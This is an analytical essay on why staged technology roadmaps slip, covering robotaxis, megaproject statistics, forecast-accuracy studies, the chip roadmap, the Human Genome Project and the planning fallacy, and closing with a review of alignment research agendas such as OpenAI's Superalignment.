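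Tesla is several years behind. Its Austin service opened in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat of each car. In August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the whole fleet there seemed to be running without them. In November, Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla offers rides with no monitor, after Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (*特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*, 2026). All seven are in Texas and Florida. Tesla also runs a service in California, but with a person at the wheel.

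James (2026) reported in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that Tesla had passed one million unsupervised miles by early September, up from 380,000 in late July. Human drivers would be involved in less than one reported injury over a million miles, so it is too early to judge the cars' safety even on injuries. Tesla also plans to sell its two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, to private customers by the end of the year, but Dow (2026) points out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that buyers would not yet be able to use it.

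### What the forecasters got wrong

The forecasters were right that a car could drive itself through a busy city without help from anyone inside it. Waymo has shown this on a large enough scale to leave little doubt, and Baidu and other companies run driverless taxis in China. Ford and GM gave up, but other companies later built roughly what Ford and GM had promised, which suggests that the two failed more because of money, management and timing than because the technology was infeasible.

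Where the promised service arrived at all, it came roughly three to six years late. The timetables were more seriously wrong about how widely the cars would operate. Before October's expansion, the twelve Waymo areas with published sizes covered about 3,900 square kilometres, less than 0.05% of American land. These areas include some of the country's densest cities, so they cover a much larger share of the population, but the service is still far from a car that can go anywhere.

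A car that works everywhere is a different product from a taxi that works in 14 cities, because it has to cope with snow, unmapped roads and places with no support staff nearby. Nobody has built a Level 5 car, so we still don't know whether the most ambitious forecasts were technically feasible. Tesla also made a technical claim that proved wrong. In 2016 it said that every new car had the hardware for full self-driving, but in January 2025 Musk conceded that even cars with a later computer would need that computer replaced.

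Waymo still works in stages, but it now divides them by city. In September it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa to some of the tens of thousands of people who had signed up. Six weeks later, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone could hail a ride in San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio. Each new city opens on its own date, and Waymo can find problems there while the fleet is small. The SAE level stays at 4 throughout.

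## Are these four cases typical, and which roadmaps held?

These four technologies are a biased sample. People bring them up in discussions of planning because they were late, so their lateness is weak evidence about how often staged plans slip. A fairer estimate has to come from projects that researchers chose without regard to outcome, including the plans that worked, which attract much less attention.

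### Large projects in general

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, has built the best-known database of their outcomes. His co-author Dan Gardner described it to Mind Tools (2023), a training company, as more than 16,000 projects of about 24 types, including IT systems, dams and Olympic Games. In another clip from the interview, Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), he gave the success rates:

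- A little under half of the projects came in on budget.
- About 8.5 percent came in on budget and on time.
- About 0.5 percent did both and also delivered the promised benefits.

More than four in five of the projects that kept to their budgets still finished late. Most of them used familiar technology, so a plan can run years behind even when it doesn't depend on solving new physics. Knowing the odds doesn't fix the problem either. The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023) points out that Flyvbjerg's own team helped assess the risks of HS2, a British railway whose costs have doubled.

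Flyvbjerg's earlier estimate, in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), was even gloomier. He gave a very large project a one in ten chance of being on budget, the same chance of being on schedule, and the same chance of delivering its benefits, then multiplied these to get one success in a thousand. This assumes the three outcomes are independent. They probably aren't, since delays usually cost money, so the true share should be higher. He also remarked that long lists of failures are much easier to produce than lists of successes. He meant that successes are rare, but his remark also gives reason to wonder whether such collections overrepresent failures.

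Researchers at Boston University found a similar pattern in 662 energy projects from 83 countries. According to Hurley's report on the study for the university, more than 60 percent went over budget, and the average project cost 40 percent more than expected and took almost two years longer. Nuclear plants did worst, with an average overrun of 102.5 percent, while solar farms and transmission lines often finished early or below cost. Flyvbjerg also found that solar projects avoid overruns better than any other type. In Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*, he says this is because people are bad at getting things right the first time. Builders of a solar farm can learn as they go because they install the same small unit thousands of times, whereas each big fusion machine was the first of its kind.

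Both collections consist largely of projects that somebody decided to build, and plans that never get that far can do much worse. *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (2024) followed 137 projects that companies around the world had announced for 2022 to make hydrogen by splitting water with renewable electricity. By the end of that year, more than 95 percent of the announced capacity was not in place, and 207 projects announced for 2023 showed similar trends. Announcing a plant costs very little, and so does publishing a roadmap.

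By these standards, it is normal for a plan to be late, but less common for it to be ten years late, as laser ignition was, or seventeen, as quantum error correction was.

### How old forecasts have scored

A milestone with a date is often also a forecast, and several teams have checked how old technology forecasts turned out. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored about 300. They allowed an error of 30 percent of the time between the forecast and its predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same rule to forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Mullins found 761 usable forecasts in 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, but could determine the outcomes of only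 435.

Other researchers relied on expert judgement. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, asked ten senior US Army scientists to rate 81 forecasts about 2020 that various writers made in the 1990s. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel rate 100 innovations that two futurists in 1967 had called very likely.

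| Study | Forecasts checked | Share judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, on technology | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, on technology, population, the economy and other subjects | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, on military technology | 76% on average, with partial credit |
| Albright | 100, on innovations by 2000 | Under 50% |

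The gap between 14 and 76 percent comes partly from scoring. Kott and Perconti gave full credit if a working system existed anywhere by 2020, even if it had appeared in 2001. They left out forecasts too vague to judge and did not count technologies the forecasters had failed to foresee. Their result means that most of the predicted technologies came to exist. Fye's team required them to arrive at about the right time, which is much harder. The team also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The forecasters of self-driving cars were likewise better at predicting whether the technology would arrive than when.

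Forecasts about information technology did better than forecasts about physical things. Kott and Perconti give average scores of 0.87 for sensing, computing and communications and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. They report that Albright's panel judged about 80 percent of the computing and communications forecasts correct, but less than half of those in other fields. Albright suggested that computing had steady trends that forecasters could already see in 1967.

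Two of these studies are often cited for the finding that forecasts err early and late about equally often. That finding is weak evidence against excessive optimism, because Mullins could measure an error in years only when the event had happened, as it had for 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis. The comparison leaves out technologies that still haven't appeared decades later, and those cases suggest that planners were too optimistic.

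Mullins also concluded that every method beat a random guess, which would be right 21 percent of the time. The test used can't support that conclusion, because it could only show that a method was worse than guessing. Forecasts by expert panels succeeded 17 percent of the time, but this isn't good evidence against experts, because all but one of those forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report.

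Luke Muehlhauser, whose employer commissioned Mullins' study, thought he had learned little from the exercise and listed his reasons in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019).

Many old forecasts were too vague to judge. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected a central data store with "wide access", which could mean thousands of users or billions. Hardly any forecasters said how confident they were, and few had reason to expect that anyone would check their forecasts. He also found the random-guess baselines unconvincing. Without a good baseline, a high score may only mean that the forecasts were easy.

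A newer study shows how much the baseline matters. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) tested a program that predicts which medical research topics will take off, meaning that their yearly number of papers will triple within three years and reach at least 100. Of its 120 picks, 85 succeeded. Random picks would have produced about 2 successes if drawn from all the topics in the database, and about 27 if drawn from the program's own list of candidates. The program therefore did 47 times better than random picks from the database, but three times better than random picks from its own list.

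Gracia's company built the program, and he developed it knowing the outcomes, so the six sealed lists he plans to score in 2029 and 2030 will be a better test. He also looked at the topics that eight research funders supported most often. Between 21 and 36 percent of these took off, compared with 22 percent for chance, though his method of matching names may have disadvantaged the funders. He found no commercial provider or public programme that publishes scores for its own past lists.

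### The chip makers' roadmap

The semiconductor industry has the best record of any long technology roadmap. At the industry's 1992 workshop, about 200 people from companies, universities and government planned five further generations of chips, up to 2007. Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, reproduce the targets. The main one was feature size, the width of the smallest details on a chip, in thousandths of a millimetre. Intel's products give a fair idea of what followed:

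| Feature size | Planned | Intel's first products |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1995 | 1995 |
| 0.25 | 1998 | 1997 |
| 0.18 | 2001 | 1999 |
| 0.12 | 2004 | 2001, at 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2007 | 2004, at 0.09 |

A government-backed workshop in 1991 proposed reaching 0.12 by 2000. People in the industry thought this was possible but doubted it was worth the cost, and the 1992 planners chose a slower schedule, which turned out to be less accurate than the workshop's.

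Other targets did not hold. The planners expected 16-gigabit memory chips, each 1,000 square millimetres in area, by 2007. Manufacturers found it cheaper to keep memory chips small, and 16-gigabit chips went into mass production only around 2018. AnandTech's *Looking to the Future* compared an older roadmap with the chips of 2016 and found that features had shrunk faster, and more separate components had moved onto the processor, than the roadmap predicted.

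The planners started with several advantages. They had a process that already worked, and Spencer and Seidel saw no major physical limits for the next 15 to 20 years. One of their main measures was the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon, which is close to what customers pay for. They divided that cost among the production steps, with 35 percent for lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light. Sales funded the work, and buyers of each generation wanted more of the same from the next, whereas molecular manufacturing had no such chain of buyers.

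They also left some methods open. In the late 1980s an earlier group listed X-ray lithography as an option for the 0.35-micron generation. The industry decided only in 1994 to extend the use of its existing ultraviolet light source instead, and it still met the 1995 date.

### Did it hold because firms worked to it?

Some people think the chip roadmap was more an agreement than a forecast. No chip maker could move to a new generation alone, because it needed new machines and materials from dozens of suppliers at once. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's Law at Intel, argues that Gordon Moore and his associates created the roadmaps to set the industry's direction and pace. (Moore's Law is his observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals.) The trade site SemiWiki also credits the roadmap with helping equipment makers focus on milestones.

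Coordination is probably part of the explanation. A supplier that trusts the date can start work years in advance, and a chip maker that knows everyone else's date has a reason to try to beat it. But the trend was almost three decades old when the planners extended it. When they met again in 1994, they assumed it would continue for another 15 years, mainly because they could not agree on how it would slow down.

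Electronics does not automatically improve at a steady pace. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) studied 1.74 million product records for electronic components. In the 29 capabilities it examined most closely, 78 percent of the bursts of substantial improvement lasted a single year. Adding data on competing products and manufacturers did not help predict the next advance. This fits the view that the chip industry's even pace took deliberate effort, although averaging over many components would also smooth out the jumps.

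Agreement on the roadmap did not make all its targets physically achievable. The 2001 edition projected clock speeds above 11 gigahertz by 2010. Chips that fast would have overheated, and most processors in 2010 ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz.

The semiconductor roadmap ended in 2016, when the industry published the last edition. It had depended on many firms needing a common schedule. SemiWiki counts 19 companies developing leading-edge factories in 2001 and four at the time of its article. Semiconductor Digest explains that each remaining company had its own secret roadmap and little reason to compare plans with its rivals.

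### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. American planners gave it 15 years and about $3 billion. The researchers announced a working draft in June 2000 and finished in April 2003, more than two years early and slightly under budget.

They too began with a working process. Frederick Sanger had published a method for reading DNA in 1977, and automated machines had been on sale since the mid-1980s. The method was far too slow and expensive for a whole genome, so the plan was mostly to make it faster and cheaper. Progress was easy to measure in letters read, errors per letter and cost per letter. The planners revised their targets every few years, and the American government funded the work steadily.

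Yet the project looked far behind schedule for most of its life. In 1998, with more than half the time gone, researchers had finished only about 6 percent of the sequence. They had spent the early years making maps and improving their methods, and output then grew very quickly. That year a private company, Celera, announced plans to sequence the genome in three years, and the public project moved its own completion date from 2005 to 2003. Competition therefore accounts for part of the project's success.

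The definition of "finished" also helped. It covered the parts of the genome that contain genes and left out highly repetitive stretches, about 8 percent of the total, that the machines of the time could not read. Researchers completed those only in 2022. This was a sensible definition, since the excluded parts were of less immediate use. The medical benefits came much more slowly than the sequence. When politicians announced the draft in 2000, they spoke of transforming the treatment of most diseases, and reaching the milestone delivered only part of that.

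### Forecasts that were too slow

Roadmaps and official projections can also underestimate progress. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar power. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016 and had more than 1,000 gigawatts by the end of 2022. The agency kept raising its projections, but for years they were still too low.

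The agency's scenarios showed what would happen under particular government policies, so they weren't forecasts, but policies alone don't explain the error. Solar panels had been getting cheaper by roughly a fifth with every doubling of total production since the 1970s. Subsidies, first in countries such as Germany and later in China, increased production, which lowered prices and made further growth cheaper. Anyone who had extended the trend would have done better than the agency's experts. Some forecasts of AI progress have also underestimated its speed.

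### Features and outcomes

The table below sets these cases beside the earlier ones. Solar power is there for comparison, although it followed no single plan.

| Case | Working process at the start | Measurable goal | Known physics | Stable money | Owner | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic fusion, 1976 plan | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Three of four main machines never built |
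| Laser ignition | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Ten years late |
| Molecular manufacturing | No | Partly | Disputed | No | No | Lapsed |
| Quantum error correction, 2007 goal | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Key result 17 years late |
| IBM's qubit counts | Yes | Yes, but a poor measure | Yes | Yes | Yes | On time, partly hollow |
| Self-driving taxis | Only in demonstrations | Partly | Yes | Varied | Yes | Three to six years late, in few places |
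| Chip roadmap, 1992 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Early on feature size |
| Human Genome Project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two years early |
| Solar power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Varied | No | Far ahead of projections |

The first column separates the cases most clearly. Every effort that began with a working process was on time or early, and all the others were late or lapsed. An owner and stable funding were not enough for laser ignition, while solar power grew quickly without an owner.

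Nine cases cannot prove much, however. They are not a random sample, and the features tend to occur together, since a process that already works makes it easier to measure progress and attract money. It is also easy to let the known outcomes influence the entries in such a table. In 2017, an optimist could have looked at the cars driving themselves around Phoenix and written "yes" in the first column for self-driving taxis.

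Cases outside the table break the pattern in both directions. Engineers have had working nuclear reactors since the 1950s, yet nuclear plants had the worst delays and overruns in the Boston University data. When President Kennedy proposed in May 1961 to land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, the United States had 15 minutes of experience in human spaceflight. Apollo met the deadline with five months to spare. Its engineers knew the physics well, and NASA's funding peaked at more than 4 percent of the federal budget.

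## Why do staged plans slip?

The roadmaps that stayed on schedule had mostly started from a process that already worked, but this doesn't explain why the others ran late. The delays have several causes, which need different remedies. Some of the delay follows from the structure of a staged plan, because even an honest and well-informed planner who adds up the stages in the usual way will name a date that is too early. The rest comes from errors of judgement, the rewards for naming an early date, and things nobody knew at the start.

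### Chains and meeting points

Suppose a plan has five stages, each stage has to succeed before the next can begin, and each has an 80 percent chance of success. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the plan is about twice as likely to fail as to succeed, even though each stage looks fairly safe. For the whole plan to have an 80 percent chance of success, each stage would need about a 96 percent chance.

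Parallel work causes a similar problem with dates. If a stage needs three prerequisites, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of being ready on time, the stage has a 12.5 percent chance of starting on time. Finishing one prerequisite early doesn't make up for another being late, because the stage can't start until all three are ready.

A milestone that depends on several lines of work is usually more likely to be late than any one of them, which schedulers call *merge bias*. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* describes a Coast Guard ship whose preliminary delivery depended on 57 converging lines of work. If these were independent, each would need an almost 99 percent chance of finishing on time for the delivery to have a 50 percent chance. The schedule had 3,920 activities left in February 2011, and a management review two months earlier had identified only one risk.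 ITER has the same problem on a larger scale, since a defect in one supplier's parts can delay assembly even if the other suppliers deliver on time.

These multiplications assume that the stages are independent, but they rarely are, because the same team, funder or physical effect may decide several of them. If one fact settled all five stages, the plan's chance of success would be 80 percent instead of 33. If one fact settled all three prerequisites, the chance of their being ready together would be 50 percent instead of 12.5. Most real plans fall between full independence and full dependence.

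A forecaster can be much too pessimistic if he doesn't estimate the chance of passing each stage given that the earlier ones have been passed. Nate Silver made this mistake in August 2015, when he listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each, which made at most 2 percent overall. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 75 percent.

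*Multiple stage fallacy*, which uses this example, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's advice to avoid multiplying stage probabilities altogether. Yudkowsky argues that people who are reluctant to state high probabilities can push their estimate for anything towards zero by dividing it into enough stages. This is a good warning, but the multiplication is sound if each probability assumes the earlier stages succeeded and every stage is necessary.

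Roadmaps often include stages that turn out to be unnecessary. For example, quantum researchers never needed the concatenated code that their 2012 goal called for. Multiplying the stage probabilities therefore gives the chance of succeeding by the planned route, which is lower than the chance of reaching the goal by some route.

### Why durations add up to more than expected

A stage can't finish early by more than its planned length, but it can finish late by much more than that. The campaign to achieve laser ignition was supposed to take about three years, and ignition came ten years after the deadline.

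To see what this does to a plan, take five stages in a row, each with a *median* duration of two years, meaning that it is as likely to take less than two years as more. Let the durations follow a *lognormal* distribution, a common model for quantities that can't fall below zero but have a long upper tail, with a spread of 0.6. (The spread is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the duration.) About two thirds of the time, such a stage takes between 1.1 and 3.6 years. One time in ten, it takes more than 4.3 years. The average is higher than the median, because the long delays pull it up:

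average = 2 × e^(0.6² / 2) = 2 × e^0.18 ≈ 2.4 years

Five stages therefore take twelve years on average. A planner who adds the five medians will promise ten years, and if the stages are independent, the chance of finishing by then is only about one in three. Although each stage has an even chance of meeting its own date, one bad overrun usually adds more time than the other stages can save. A planner who instead adds the most likely duration of each stage, about 1.4 years, will promise seven years and have less than one chance in twenty of finishing by then.

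Correlation changes these odds, though not the average:

| Correlation between stage durations | Average total | Chance of finishing within ten years | Total exceeded one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | 32% | 16.6 years |
| Half | 12 years | 44% | 19.5 years |
| Complete | 12 years | 50% | 21.6 years |

When the outcomes of a plan's stages are correlated, the plan is more likely to meet its date, but its worst outcomes get worse. The stages of the 1976 fusion plan were linked because they all depended on the same congressional budget, and because work on each big machine was to begin before the previous one had produced results. Overlapping the stages shortened the schedule on paper, but an unexpected problem with one machine could force engineers to redesign the next after they had started building it.

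Parallel work also lengthens the tail. If a stage consists of three independent tasks, each with the same two-year median and the same spread, the slowest task has a median of about 3.3 years.

The spread of 0.6 is only an illustration, and a team repeating a familiar process should have a narrower one. With a spread of 0.3, the average total falls to 10.5 years, and the chance of finishing within ten years rises to about 40 percent. This may partly explain why chip makers kept to their dates and fusion researchers did not.

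### The planning fallacy

Staged plans also slip because people usually underestimate how long each stage will take. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this tendency the *planning fallacy*. They observed that scientists and writers keep making this mistake despite plenty of experience of missing their own schedules. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), they blamed an "internal approach", in which people think through the parts of the current project and neglect how long similar projects took.

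A builder may be right that a strike, a late delivery and freak weather are each unlikely. But if ten independent mishaps each have a 10 percent chance of happening, there is a 65 percent chance of at least one. Kahneman and Tversky also thought that the margins people add for delays are usually too small, because people stay too close to their first estimate.

The best-known measurements come from *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), in which Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students close to finishing an honours thesis when they would hand it in.

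| Forecast requested | Average answer | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| If everything went as well as it possibly could | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Most accurate prediction | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| If everything went as poorly as it possibly could | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, not counting four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. More than half missed even their own worst-case date. Although their forecasts were a poor guide to when they would finish, they were a fairly good guide to the order, since students who predicted a longer time did tend to take longer (the correlation was 0.77).

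Buehler and colleagues ran further experiments to find out why students' predictions were too optimistic. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were equally optimistic, so they were not just trying to look good. Their predictions were also more than hopes, since on average they said they were 74 percent sure of meeting their dates for academic work. They met 37 percent of them. When another group thought aloud while predicting, 71 percent of their thoughts were about how the work would go, 3 percent were about possible obstacles and 1 percent were about past problems. Students tended to blame an earlier delay on something external and temporary. The optimism disappeared when the researchers had them connect their past experience to the new prediction.

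When people finished depended more on real deadlines than on their own predictions. In one experiment, students with a deadline about 13 days away expected to finish in 6 days and took 11. Most roadmap dates are more like the students' predictions than their deadlines, because nobody penalises the planners for missing them.

Kahneman and Tversky cite the same bias in engineers' estimates of power station repairs, and *Backward planning* lists studies that found it in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks. Still, the habits of one student planning a thesis may not carry over to a committee of experts planning a fusion reactor.

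The clearest case of slippage among the four technologies is the release of the molecular manufacturing roadmap itself. The document came out more than a year late, even though writing a report is familiar work that needs no new physics. The project also already had its grant, so there was little to gain from naming an early date.

The students' explanations also have a parallel in fusion planning. A planner who treats each funding cut as an exception will keep assuming that there will be no cuts in the next two decades.

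### Dates that win money

Planners may also practise *strategic optimism*, deliberately understating costs and overstating benefits because their projects are competing for a limited budget (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2015, *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*). Most don't admit to it, but Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, did when a new transport terminal ran about $300 million over budget. *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (Flyvbjerg) quotes him as saying that for civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment". Brown added that nobody would ever approve anything if they knew the real cost, so the idea was to start digging.

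Incentives can make planned dates too early even if nobody misleads anyone. Suppose five teams honestly estimate the length of a job that will take ten years, and their estimates scatter around ten with a standard deviation of two years. The shortest of the five estimates will average about 7.7 years. A funder who always backs the team with the shortest estimate will see projects finish more than two years late on average, even though the teams' estimates were right on average. Investors choosing between self-driving car companies, or governments choosing between reactor designs, may be making this mistake.

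Of the earlier cases, General Motors' 2017 promise of large-scale robotaxis in 2019 looks most like strategic optimism, since the company was making its case to investors. But ordinary misjudgement explains it equally well. The company's engineers had seen several years of rapid progress, and many people who owned no shares in it also expected driverless taxis by about 2020. The same doubt applies to the 1990 fusion plan. Some of the people who wrote it ran the laboratories that would have spent the money. They may have exaggerated, or they may have believed in their own machines, as people who devote their careers to a technology usually do.

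Flyvbjerg and Sunstein think the two causes often blend. They suspect that *motivated reasoning*, in which people sincerely come to believe what suits them, plays a large part, and they describe a "grey area" where even the planners may not know which cause is at work. An internal schedule with later dates than the public one would be strong evidence of strategy. Without such a schedule, we can infer little from a wrong date about the motive of the person who set it.

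### When a milestone becomes the goal

Planners choose a milestone because reaching it normally goes along with progress towards the final goal. Once money or reputation depends on the milestone, people look for the easiest way to reach it, which may involve much less progress. This is a version of *Goodhart's law*, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control.

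The contractor for DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle stayed fairly close to the schedule of yearly demonstrations by using existing techniques and easy routes, but it did little of the research that the demonstrations were meant to prompt.

A team can reach hollow milestones like these without doing the hard research, but it still has to do that research before the final stage can succeed. If it puts the research off, the plan appears to be on schedule for years, then slips all at once after most of the money has been spent.

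Managers can also hide slippage by moving the baseline it is measured against. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, calls rebaselining "the oldest and most-used trick in the book". He says the organisers of the 2012 London Olympics used it to make a large cost overrun look like a small saving, and the promoters of the Øresund bridge between Denmark and Sweden used it to hide an overrun. A new baseline can be legitimate when the old one has become useless, as long as managers keep publishing the original figures beside it.

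### Stages that nobody can describe yet

A planner can describe the next experiment in detail, but the one after it usually depends on the result. Stages planned beyond the first real unknown are guesses about which problem researchers will face. Even the American quantum computing panel, which admitted that it could not schedule theoretical advances, built its 2012 goal around a technique that the field largely abandoned.

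Detailed plans can disguise this ignorance. The economist Albert Hirschman, who studied development projects in poorer countries in the 1960s, describes a "pseudo-comprehensive-program" technique in *The principle of the hiding hand* (Hirschman, 1967), by which experts who don't know the real solution recommend a bit of everything. His example was a 1951 report on Uruguayan farming, which covered fences, fertiliser, weeds, animal disease, transport, prices and much else. It gave the impression that people only had to carry out the recommendations, although the important technical breakthroughs were still missing. Hirschman argued that experts who understood the problem would propose something much narrower. A long list also protects the experts, since nobody can do everything on it and they can blame any failure on the parts left undone.

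Hirschman found that promoters also liked to present new ventures as copies of successful old ones. After the Second World War, they compared many river development schemes to the Tennessee Valley Authority in the United States, however different the rivers were. The molecular manufacturing planners did something similar, though more innocently, when they copied the format of the chip makers' roadmap without a working process to apply it to.

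Hard cases also tend to be left until last, because engineers sensibly fix the most common failures first. Suppose a driverless car has 1,000 kinds of failure, the second half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. Fixing the ten most common kinds removes 39 percent of failures, and fixing 100 removes 69 percent. Removing 90 percent takes about 470 fixes, and removing 99 percent takes about 930. The later ones also take longer to find, because the rarest kind occurs a thousand times less often than the most common. Anyone who extrapolates from the first year of such a project will therefore expect it to finish far too soon. Self-driving cars followed roughly this pattern, from the tests in a staged city in 2007 to the San Francisco power cut of 2025.

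Planners also easily leave out the work of fitting the parts together, because it doesn't belong to any one part. A system with 20 components has 190 pairs that might interfere with each other. QuEra's 2025 quantum computing milestone ran into trouble at this step because its academic partners had demonstrated the parts only in separate experiments.

The delay in laser ignition could illustrate skewed durations or missing knowledge equally well. The two explanations overlap here because unknown physics is one of the main reasons some stages take so long.

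### Does underestimating difficulty help?

Hirschman thought planners' ignorance could be useful. In the 1950s a large paper mill opened in what was then East Pakistan to make pulp from the local bamboo. In the mill's seventh year, the bamboo that supplied about 85 percent of its raw material flowered and died, as it does once every 50 to 70 years. The managers imported pulp, collected bamboo from villages across the region, cut other wood, and began research into faster-growing plants. Hirschman expected the mill to end up with a safer, more varied supply.

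Hirschman concluded that people underestimate their own creativity, so they would refuse many worthwhile projects if they could see the difficulties in advance. A "hiding hand" conceals the difficulties until people have committed, and then they find solutions. For this to work, the trouble must not come too early. Hirschman contrasted a scheme to grow groundnuts in East Africa, which its managers abandoned after a few years, with a hydroelectric station in Uganda that ran into similar financial trouble. The station was already built, so its managers looked for new customers and eventually found them in Kenya.

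Gates counteract the hiding hand because they are meant to expose difficulties while little would be lost by stopping. If Hirschman was right about most projects, planners should use fewer gates and worry less about optimistic dates.

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein tested Hirschman's "hiding hand" on 2,062 infrastructure projects in 104 countries. If it were typical, benefits should exceed their forecasts by more than costs do. Instead, costs averaged 39 percent above forecast and benefits 10 percent below. Of the 327 projects with data on both, only 22 percent fitted Hirschman's pattern. One was Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45 percent more than planned but brought 90 percent more benefit. The other 78 percent fitted what they call the "malevolent" hiding hand, in which planners don't see the difficulties ahead and then fail to overcome them. Hirschman had expected planners to learn, but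 cost overruns showed no sign of shrinking over the decades.

Hirschman drew his conclusion from 11 projects, and some that he counted as successes later failed. According to Flyvbjerg, even Lavagnon Ika, a critic of Flyvbjerg's work, called the paper mill "a disastrous development failure".

Ika also found the opposite. He asked World Bank supervisors to rate a project they knew, and among 161 answers the hiding hand appeared four times as often as the planning fallacy, which appeared in only 3 percent. Flyvbjerg objects that these were recollections rather than measurements, and that Ika counted four of the seven points on his scale as success. Both objections are fair. The lopsided scale probably can't explain a figure as low as 3 percent by itself, since random answers would still produce plenty of failures. If supervisors also picked projects that had gone well and remembered them favorably,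 that might explain the rest.

Other critics said Flyvbjerg had ignored wider economic benefits. He cites a review that found these typically add 10 to 20 percent to a transport project's benefits when they exist at all, which is too little to offset the average overrun.

The test is convincing for roads, railways and dams, but weaker evidence about research. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein measured benefits mostly by how many people used a facility, or how much power it produced, in its first year. A railway can't attract a thousand times more passengers than expected, but one successful research programme might repay the cost of many failures. Counting each project equally would miss that. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein also didn't try to separate out the projects that people would have rejected if they had known the true cost, the ones that interested Hirschman most.

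Google and General Motors both underestimated how hard it would be to build self-driving cars. Google's engineers eventually found the solutions they needed, but GM gave up on Cruise. American funders of fusion never became as committed as Hirschman's theory requires, so researchers weren't guaranteed enough time to solve the problems that the early plans had hidden.

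## What became of alignment research agendas that set out stages?

Alignment agendas are younger than the technology roadmaps, and few include dates. Many still have a deadline, because the work has to be finished before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at almost any intellectual task. Nobody knows when that will be. Although the agendas are young, several are old enough to assess.

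| Agenda | Stages | Date or condition | State in December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment, 2023 | Train an automated alignment researcher, validate it, stress-test the process | July 2027 | OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 | Abandoned |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), 2017 | Steps leading from understandable AI designs to a safe future | Before others build AGI | MIRI gave up its main research project in 2020 and now puts policy first | Abandoned |
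| John Wentworth's "The Plan", 2021 | Understand agency, then give an AI the right goal | A shared research paradigm by about 2026 | First stage unfinished | Late, with a redefined second stage |
| Safeguarded AI, from the British agency ARIA, 2024 | Build mathematical tools, train AI to use them, apply them | End of the programme | ARIA dropped the planned training of special AI systems | Partly bypassed |
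| Full mechanistic interpretability | Find a model's concepts, trace how they interact, explain the whole model | None, but Anthropic set a related target for 2027 | Two leading teams have turned to nearer goals | Abandoned as the main goal, perhaps bypassed |

### Superalignment

OpenAI's programme looked the most like a technology roadmap, because it had an owner, a budget and a date. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the company four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, AI much smarter than people. OpenAI would first build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. Aligning that first system would take three steps:

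- Develop a way to train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, partly by having other AI systems help with the judging.
- Validate the result by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
- Stress-test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that the methods catch the worst kinds.

OpenAI also said what would count as success, which few alignment plans do. It would have to convince the machine learning and safety communities, with evidence and arguments, that it had solved the problem.

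OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people ten months later. The company had pledged the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over the four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never got anything close to that. Managers routinely turned down the team's requests for extra capacity. One of these people said nobody had ever defined whether the pledge meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year.

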